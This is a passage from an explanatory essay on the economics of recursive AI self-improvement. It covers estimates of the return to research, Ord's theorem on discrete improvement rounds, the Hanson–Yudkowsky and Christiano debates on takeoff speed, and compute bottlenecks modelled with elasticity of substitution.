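δ and C are constant, so together they act as k in the growth equation, and the exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. This exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1.

Economists use r for the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.5, a doubling of effort makes AI systems 2.8 times as efficient. The laboratory can then run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, which is more than it needs for the next doubling of effort, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.5, the same doubling makes the systems only 1.4 times as efficient. The laboratory then has fewer researchers than it needs for the next doubling, and progress slows.

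Ord uses r for the exponent called p here, while Tadepalli and Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β. With r in the second sense, p = 1 + β(r − 1), so p and r cross 1 together. They are equal if β is 1, but otherwise they can differ a good deal. If r is 2, for example, p is 1.5 when β is 0.5 and 1.2 when β is 0.2. So r determines whether a fully automated loop accelerates, but how quickly it does so also depends on β.

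Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of earlier estimates for three fields of AI. These values give a growth exponent of 1.39, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace takes five weeks. The calculation assumes full automation, constant returns to research effort and no other bottleneck. These assumptions have to fail fairly soon after the example ends, because the same calculation gives infinite growth about two months later.

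The λ value of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast, although Jones introduced λ to represent duplicated work. With λ at 1 and the same ratio r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, but a good estimate of r is not enough to forecast the speed.

The step L = CA is also weak because it treats having more AI researchers as equivalent to having better ones. Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. Forecasts could be too high if a million copies of a mediocre system achieve less than their number suggests, or too low if a system with better judgement achieves more than the number of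 copies would indicate. Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than in an explosion. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are.

### Harder ideas, steady progress

One can estimate r without separating λ from β. Suppose that technology and research effort have both grown at steady rates. In Jones's model, the growth rate of A stays constant only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. So λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology, and therefore

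r = λ/β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence on both quantities. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. By the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 6.8 per cent a year. It fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85 per cent of the individual companies sampled.

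Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the American economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while research effort had risen 23-fold. They used figures for the whole economy to test whether new technologies make up for declining returns from older ones, as when electricity replaced steam. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reports that economists have argued intensely over such results but largely agree about what the data show.

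These findings are strong evidence that β is above zero, but they do not show that r is below 1. In chip-making, r was about 5, because transistor density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 6.8 per cent. In the American economy, r was below 1, because productivity grew more slowly than research effort, which grew by 4.3 per cent a year. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but more research effort still produced large gains in chip-making.

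Even a return of 5 produced no explosion in chip-making, because the researchers were people, and doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers. For AI, L = CA provides this missing link between better technology and more research labor.

Falling research productivity is also partly a result of rising effort. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it may have dropped so fast in semiconductors because the industry greatly expanded its research and so used up ideas sooner. A steep fall may therefore reflect heavy research effort as much as a shortage of ideas in the field.

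### Estimates for software and AI

Software is closer to the case that matters, and progress in chess programs is unusually well recorded. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They measured how much less computing each new version needed to play as well as an earlier one. Dividing one growth rate by another gives only a rough estimate of r, so they also fitted statistical models that allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, such as the large one in 2020 when the developers added neural networks. These models gave an estimate of 0.83 for r, with a 95 per cent range from 0.53 to 1.12.

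Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that such data can settle little. To measure research effort in computer chess, one could count only the people who work on leading chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster, which lowers the estimate of r. Both counts leave out the growing amount of computing that developers use for experiments. In many fields, no measure of research effort fits the record significantly better than the implausible assumption that effort has no effect.

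Later estimates deal with AI itself, and Tadepalli has collected most of them. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast efficiency doubled in several domains with how fast the inputs grew in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson and Thomas Houlden based their estimate on computer vision in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), measured research effort by the number of people who had published in a field.

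| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Leading AI companies | About 1 | None given |
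| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most central values are at or above 1, but most ranges extend well below it. The rows are also not fully independent. Davidson contributed to two of them, several rely on computer vision, and Tadepalli's calculation reuses some earlier efficiency measurements. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement among the same number of independent studies would be.

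Much of the uncertainty comes from the numerator, which measures efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and efficiency both triple every year, which makes the return exactly 1. They also list other researchers' estimates of efficiency growth, and using those instead changes the return substantially. Because the calculation uses logarithms, a 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency gives roughly twice the return of a 3-fold gain.

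| What the efficiency estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Initial training, an earlier general estimate | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

Progress at a fully automated laboratory would fade under the lowest estimate and accelerate strongly under the highest. The higher estimates cover more of the process, including the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or agent. That is a reason to prefer them, because an automated laboratory would work on every stage. But they are harder to check, because companies have published little about the computing behind their models since 2024.

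The denominator, growth in research effort, is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues want to count human researchers, computing for experiments and computing that runs AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. Staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Computing that runs AI researchers has recently grown much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If total effort now grew 10-fold a year while efficiency still tripled, the ratio would fall to about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues keep the lower growth figure for effort because AI coding probably still accounts for a small share of spending, and because their efficiency figure dates from before the surge.

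Such rapid changes also make the shortcut unreliable, because the ratio equals λ/β only while both growth rates are steady. If self-improvement began to work, efficiency growth would speed up and the ratio would no longer measure the return. Older data therefore suit the calculation better, but they describe research that people did with almost no help from AI.

Tadepalli's estimate is the newest and comes closest to measuring the right kind of efficiency. The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how much computing a finished model uses, but most earlier estimates measured the computing needed to train one. Tadepalli started from the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and found that efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year. That rate alone would give a return of about 1.4.

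Because that record is short and covers few models, Tadepalli combined it with three estimates from training. Two of them imply that the computing needed for a fixed result halves every eight or nine months. The other counts only improvements that help small and large training runs equally, and finds a gain of about 9 per cent a year, which would put r at about 0.1. The combined figure is 2.5-fold a year, against growth in laboratory staff of about 2.4-fold, and so the central estimate of 1.07 is barely above the threshold. In simulations that varied the inputs within their ranges, r exceeded 1 in 56 per cent of cases. (Tadepalli's full condition for self-sustaining acceleration also requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough.)

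The very low figure points to a bias that could affect all these estimates. Many improvements, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, bring much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Chan and colleagues observe that computing power grew rapidly over the period the data cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have depended on larger training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, the return would be lower. They add that it could also be higher, because most estimates leave out later training and better software around the model, and because a more capable AI may contribute more than its efficiency suggests. Nobody has measured these biases well enough to say which is larger.

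### Yudkowsky and Chollet on returns

Before these estimates existed, the argument was mostly about what evolution and the history of science imply. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky framed the issue as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He argued that human evolution shows no sign of sharply falling returns, since natural selection kept favouring larger brains over millions of years. He also thought that self-improvement could do more than the history of technology suggests, because people's tools and knowledge improved while their brains stayed much the same.

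The AI researcher François Chollet took the opposite view in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. The number of researchers has grown exponentially, but Chollet judged that progress in physics, mathematics and medicine has been about linear. He reasoned that the founders of a field make the easiest discoveries, researchers in larger fields find it harder to share results and cooperate, and newcomers have an increasing amount to learn before they can contribute.

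Chollet's reasons closely match the terms of Jones's model. Easy discoveries running out and longer training are forms of β, and the difficulty of cooperation lowers λ. Bloom and colleagues' work supports the general pattern, and anyone who expects an explosion has to explain why AI research would escape it. But his example lacks the most important link, in which discoveries add researchers. A discovery in physics does not create more physicists, while a discovery that halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher lets the same chips run two. Science could therefore slow down even if an automated laboratory with the same λ and β would speed up.

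Yudkowsky's evidence has a similar gap. Larger brains helped human ancestors survive, but they did not help natural selection design the next brain, so this history shows the return on brain size for survival, not for research. His point about unchanging brains is stronger because it identifies what would be new about an AI workforce. But it doesn't include an estimate of the return, and later estimates are close enough to 1 that either man could be right.

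### Why the answer depends on the measure

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) agrees with Chollet and cites figures for AI itself. Yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly improvement on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. The paper concludes that this refutes the core mechanism of an intelligence explosion.

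The spending figures are good evidence that people and money still drove much of the progress. We can't infer much about diminishing returns from the exam scores, because scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so yearly gains must eventually shrink however fast the models improve. A model that improves from 50 to 66 per cent gains 16 points and eliminates about a third of its mistakes. One that improves from 88 to 92 per cent also eliminates a third of its mistakes but gains only 4 points.

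Chess makes the difficulty clearer. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, and, ignoring draws, a 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one. Suppose a program gains 40 points a year on an opponent that never improves.

| Years | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
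| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The chess program's progress is linear when measured in Elo points and exponential when measured by its odds of winning, while its share of games won barely rises. Ord explains that Elo points are essentially the logarithm of the odds, so papers that say chess programs improve "only" linearly could just as fairly call their progress exponential. In the growth equation, p is 1 if progress is measured by the odds and 0 if progress in the same games is measured in Elo points.

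This is a concrete case of Chalmers's warning that the argument for an explosion succeeds on some measures and fails on others. Ord finds one exception. Two measures agree on whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time if one grows without limit whenever the other does. They can still disagree about whether growth is faster than exponential. The exception helps little in practice, because observers will only ever see finite stretches of growth.

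Some measures of a system's performance can go to infinity harmlessly. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If that time becomes infinite, the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task, which would be a score of 100 per cent on another measure.

Economists choose a scale partly by convention. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth, and they note that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which exponentially growing effort eventually produces exponential progress. Neither convention fixes the value of r. Squaring a measure of technology would double both its growth rate and the estimated return. The return of 5 for chips, for example, applies to the number of transistors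 and would differ for another measure of what chips can do.

For AI, the equation L = CA gives efficiency a natural scale, since doubling it means that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. A return above 1 then has a definite meaning. Improvements in models' ability are harder to measure, because no one knows how many additional researchers a given improvement is worth. Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how a single measure should combine the two kinds of progress. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently, so measuring it would mean dividing a system's capabilities by the data and computing it took to acquire them. On this view, a company that doubled its models' skills by doubling their training might not have made them any more intelligent.

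Cunningham and colleagues do not need a correct scale for capability because they follow the whole loop. They multiply two percentages: the gain in capability from a 1 per cent gain in efficiency, and the gain in research effort from a 1 per cent gain in capability. Squaring the measure of capability doubles the first percentage and halves the second, so the product stays the same. Researchers can therefore use any consistent index of capability to test whether efficiency will accelerate, as long as they measure both links.

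## Why improvement might come in leaps

AI improves in rounds, because a better training method adds nothing to the AI workforce until someone trains a model with it and the model passes its tests and starts work. The pace depends on the gain per round and on the generation time, which is how long each round takes. In the growth equation, by contrast, progress is continuous, and even the smallest gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one.

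Working in rounds is enough to produce modest jumps in improvement. Ord compares these to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The howl would grow louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Such steps are usually too brief to notice, but a round of AI research may last months or years. A laboratory whose systems double in efficiency every year could release monthly updates, each about 6 per cent better than the last, or one model a year that is twice as good. The average pace is the same, but yearly releases would look to the public like sudden jumps. Ord considers larger steps between releases dangerous because they give society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

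### Ord's theorem

To describe progress in rounds, Ord replaces the growth equation with

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Here Aₙ is the system's ability after n rounds, and f(Aₙ) is the gain from the next round. If every round takes six months, only ten fit into five years. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite then and at every later date, however steeply the gains rise. If f(A) = A², for example, a system that starts at 10 goes to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million. The continuous equation with a growth exponent of 2 would reach infinity in finite time, but this version never does. A also stays finite in any other loop whose rounds have a fixed minimum length.

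To reach infinity by a certain date, a system must complete infinitely many rounds before it. Write Tₙ for the generation time of round n and ΔAₙ for the gain. Ord proves that A reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if,

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

A passes every level by a fixed date if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to more than any finite total. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who imagined a runner completing endless, ever-shorter stretches of a track. It allows infinitely many rounds to finish by a fixed date; without it, only finitely many would finish before any given date. The second requirement is needed because gains with a finite total would never take the system past a certain level.

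A system must meet both conditions, however easily it meets one of them. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, an enormous gain. But the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so A does not reach infinity in any finite time. In another example, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. These small gains still add up to infinity, and A gets there in finite time because the round times have a finite total.

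The theorem concerns infinity, though, and progress can be very fast without becoming infinite. If six-month rounds multiplied efficiency by 2, then 4, then 8 and so on, efficiency would rise by a factor of about 36 quadrillion in five years. The last of those rounds would contain ten doublings, one every 18 days, even though each round still took six months. Ord's feeble loop, by contrast, would gain only about 14 units in a million rounds. His result is a good reason to distrust forecasts of infinite growth in finite time, but it gives little reassurance that progress would be slow. Ord notes that if AI simply made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

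### Solomonoff and Moravec

The standard example of shrinking rounds comes from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning. Ord simplifies it to the series in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, and every round doubles the speed, so the loop meets both of Ord's conditions. Meeting them is demanding, since the tenth round would require designing, manufacturing and installing a new generation of chips in about a day and a half.

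The original model was less abrupt. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer-science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and assumed that

dc/dt = sx and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here s is yearly spending on AI researchers. At s = 1, one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years while c stays at 1, and every two years once machines have doubled the community. The model reaches infinity after 4.6 years if s is 1, 11 years if s is 0.1, and 21.5 years if s is 0.01, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long.

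Solomonoff forecast a scientific community about 100 times as large, rather than an infinite one. He remarked that infinities in science usually mark the point where equations stop being valid. He also saw a weakness in his assumptions, since computing had become steadily cheaper only because radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, had kept arriving.

The roboticist Hans Moravec then asked how strong the speed-up has to be. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If that power grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If it grows as the square of knowledge, perhaps because knowledge makes computers both faster and more numerous, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations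 for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that the boundary between these outcomes is close to the exponential case. A quantity A that grows at a rate proportional to A log A never reaches infinity in finite time, but it does if the logarithm is squared.

Ord restates this in terms of rounds. It is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first, which is slower than exponential growth, but n times as fast is too little. The table applies this to a loop whose first round takes two years.

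| Speed of the nth generation | Time for 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years | None |
| n times the first | 5.9 years | 10.4 years | 15.0 years | None |
| n² times the first | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Twice the previous generation | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |

Each row assumes that a faster computer shortens the whole round in proportion. Yudkowsky, who had used the same assumption in 1996, questioned whether it holds for human engineers in his 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that nobody could copy the design. He doubted that chips would then improve ten times as fast, since the engineers would still think at the old speed. AI engineers would think faster on faster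 computers, but they would still have to wait for the factory.

### What keeps rounds long

Ord's examples of feedback loops range from seconds to decades.

- **Chip making.** Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Designing its successor could take decades.
- **Training runs.** Improving pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, takes months.
- **Experiments.** Researchers try a change on models of several sizes before they risk a full run.
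- **Deployment.** Google's engineers needed months to bring AlphaEvolve's improvements into its next version.
- **Software around the model.** An agent can redesign its own prompts and tools in seconds.

The fastest rounds of self-improvement produce the smallest gains, which weakens the argument for a rapid explosion. Ord expects that a fixed model repeatedly rewriting its own software would soon stop improving, because that software is only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. Improving the model itself produces larger gains but takes longer.

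AI could shorten the long rounds. Eth and Davidson considered a series of systems in which each makes the training of the next a little faster. Ord accepts that this could shorten rounds by a large factor but thinks their length would reach some minimum. Suppose every round doubles efficiency, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes a third less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Growth accelerates for almost three years, then settles at one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year, until the gains run out. Ord finds roughly this course plausible, with exponential growth at human speed, then a period of acceleration, then exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

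Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies the same delay with a continuous model. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R_AI = χa/σ

In this formula, a measures how much improvements in AI raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) measures how quickly research gets harder. If R_AI is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. Burtsev shows that extra research effort can push the rate of amplification towards ln(R_AI)/τ but no higher, where τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement speeds up further research. This means an improvement can multiply by at most R_AI in each cycle. With R_AI at 2 and a delay of six months, Burtsev's illustrative figure, it can grow at most fourfold a year. With a delay of one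 month, the limit is about 4,000-fold.

More researchers and more chips cannot lift this limit unless they also shorten the delay. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and later reinforcement learning. These figures would be easier to collect than a reliable measure of returns, and they would show whether the loop was getting shorter.

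### The last missing task

Progress could also jump within a round, when AI learns to do the last research task that still needed a person. Suppose a project takes people 100 days of sequential work, and an AI system does any task it can manage 100 times as fast as they do. If it can do 90 per cent of the work, the project takes 10.9 days, about nine times as fast as before. At 99 per cent it takes about two days, and at 100 per cent it takes one. Going from 90 to 99 per cent makes the project more than five times as fast, and automating the last 1 per cent roughly doubles its speed.

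Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such a task might be choosing which ideas deserve an experiment, because AI agents may lack the judgement, or "taste", to do it well. If so, better coding agents would bring smaller and smaller benefits until their judgement improved, and the remaining benefits would then arrive together.

How sudden this would be depends on how AI learns the task. A system that could do half of the last day's work would finish the project 67 times as fast as people, compared with 50 times before and 100 times under full automation. The pace leaps only if the system goes from useless to good at the task in one round. Laboratories can also work around a task that AI does badly, for instance by running many cheap experiments instead of carefully choosing a few.

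Improvement need not leap when it starts to amplify itself, either. In Burtsev's model, the rate of amplification rises smoothly from zero as R_AI passes 1, so a laboratory could pass that threshold and, for some time, see only ordinary good progress.

### Unused hardware

Capability could also jump if there is a hardware overhang, meaning that existing computers could support far more capable AI than current software gets out of them. Better software could then raise capability at once, without waiting for new chips. For example, if a new method let AI systems that do research run on a hundredth of the computing power, chips that ran 10,000 of them could run a million. Copying makes this easier. Solomonoff noted that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but the next would cost little, because the first machine's memory could be transferred to it.

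Software sometimes improves by large factors. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 20 million, or 25,000 times fewer. For a thousand names, the same method needs only about 50 times fewer. A discovery of this type helps more with larger problems, so it matters more when there are more computers available to work on them.

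However, it is hard to name cases where such a discovery suddenly transformed an important industry. One reason to expect few is that someone has usually made a poor version of a method work on a very large computer before it works well on a small one. If AI companies try each idea on their biggest clusters as soon as it shows promise, they use up the overhang gradually. It builds up only if the idea arrives nearly complete, or if nobody with enough chips takes it seriously.

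An AI company's chips are also seldom idle, so running many new AI researchers would mean taking chips from training runs or paying customers. A company can do that quickly, as OpenAI's surge in computing for AI coding showed. But it can make this kind of switch only once, because after all its chips are devoted to research, it has no more to move.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of model-building much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this alone would make progress uneven. Suppose a model needs two processes whose computing costs add together. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, then overall efficiency A is given by

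1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Let both start at 2, so that A is 1, and let AI improve only the second.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Gain from the latest doubling of A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 1.88 | 6% |

The first doubling of the second process's efficiency looks like the start of an explosion, but the fourth barely raises overall efficiency, A. However much AI improves the second process, A can never exceed 2, because the first process has become a bottleneck. If AI then learns to improve the first process too and doubles A₁ to 4, A jumps from 1.88 to 3.56, a gain of 89 per cent, because the bottleneck no longer holds back as much of the earlier improvement. Doubling A₁ at the outset would have raised A by only 33 per cent.

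A low limit on possible improvement has a similar effect. If a chip routine already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. The training contests of 2026 fit this expectation, as the agents were good at tuning but poor at coming up with new ideas.

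Breakthroughs could make self-improvement come in several separate bursts. In Burtsev's model, each research approach has a ceiling, and progress gets harder as the ceiling nears, until R_AI falls below 1. A breakthrough raises the ceiling and can push R_AI above 1 again.

Growth spurts are the best-supported of the possible sources of leaps, since they require only that AI's help be uneven, which it visibly is. They also make the data hard to interpret, because a few months of rapid gains could be either a growth spurt or the start of sustained acceleration.

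### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the longest argument about leaps, which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began on a blog in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities. Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them repeatedly, keeping the improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. He pointed out that tools have always helped to improve other tools, but the resulting bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in all of history had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

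Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Few groups have had such a lead in such an important technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

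Hanson also listed conditions that decide how far one competitor can pull ahead. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when rivals can see and copy what works. He thought information had come to leak much more easily over history, so farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations. By this argument, AI could improve very quickly across a whole industry without any single laboratory leaping ahead.

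Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this, together with the way early wins make later ones easier, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AI systems would have more of this cumulative advantage than a team of people with good tools. Engelbart's experience shows that a self-improving loop can be too weak to matter, but it is weaker evidence about a loop in which the tools do the research, because people still had to do the thinking in his.

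Yudkowsky's strongest analogy is the gap between apes and humans. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and similar in general design, yet only humans build rockets and computers. If a fairly small change in design can make so large a difference, an AI system might cross a similar gap in one step. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, so it could miss large gains in that ability until a change made for other reasons happened to produce them. AI developers look for useful abilities all the time and are less likely to miss such gains. A stronger form of the analogy compares the average person with the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brains were about the same size. Christiano accepted that his answer is somewhat weaker there, since evolution came closer to selecting humans for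 technical ability.

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. By this argument, a good self-improving AI will come before an excellent one, and a mediocre one before that. Each will speed up research and use up some of the easy gains, leaving fewer for its successor to discover in a rush.

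Yudkowsky replied that some technologies do nothing useful until they reach a threshold. Physicists experimented with nuclear systems before those systems produced much net power, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slower versions of their successful aeroplane. He added, reasonably, that people can always find forerunners afterwards, whether or not the change was sudden. EURISKO, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Karpathy's agent are mediocre self-improvers that came before any excellent one, but that fits both views. Christiano's view also requires the later forerunners to have nearly as much effect as what follows them. Progress since 2025 somewhat supports Christiano's view, because AI systems took over coding and experiments while still weak at choosing research directions.

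### Fast and discontinuous

Much of this dispute comes from different definitions of "slow" and "fast". Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 24 years to double, so even his slow takeoff includes growth about six times as fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts lists alongside Christiano's, uses "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. A three-year transition could therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, even though the people living through it would find it alarmingly quick.

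Speed is the amount of change in a given time, while a discontinuity is a jump that skips the levels in between. The essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* illustrates the difference with Mount Everest, whose face is very steep but continuous. It describes a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

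Burtsev makes the same point with a smooth equation. He assumes that human-level AI lies halfway to the ceiling of the present approach and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. With no feedback, getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years. Strong feedback cuts this to 2.7 years, and the strongest feedback he tries cuts it to less than six months. No scenario contains a jump. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths for illustration and did not measure them.

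Whether change looks sudden also depends on what people measure. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 1 per cent of world output and triples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. World output grows by 5 per cent in the first year, 42 per cent in the fourth and 137 per cent in the sixth, even though the AI part's growth rate never changes. The leap would look sudden to someone who tracked only total output, but tracking the AI part would have given several years' warning.

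## What can hold the loop back

Rapid improvement ends when a part of the work that AI cannot speed up becomes a bottleneck. AI research takes computing power, data and human judgement as well as coding, and better AI does not automatically bring more of each. The inputs premise is that none of these inputs is scarce enough to stop the loop. A shortage slows the loop less if a more plentiful input can replace the scarce one.

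### Substitutes and complements

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's model). Two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Bakers and ovens are complements, since a bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula of this kind to AI research. Let L be research labour, whether human or AI, and E the computing available for experiments. If the two count equally, research effort R is

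R = (½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E), and as σ approaches 1 it becomes the square root of L × E. In the table, E stays at 1 and only the labour increases.

| Labour | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

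If labour and compute are strong complements, ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the output, and no amount of labour can more than double output. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the output, and more labour can raise output without limit.

These differences change what a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips needs to keep accelerating. If labour and compute are substitutes, the return to research must exceed 1, as in the simpler model. At σ = 1, with compute given half the weight, the return must exceed 2, which is higher than nearly all the central estimates. If the two are complements, acceleration can last only if discoveries get easier as they accumulate. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because it would mean a fixed number of people could have produced an explosion without AI.

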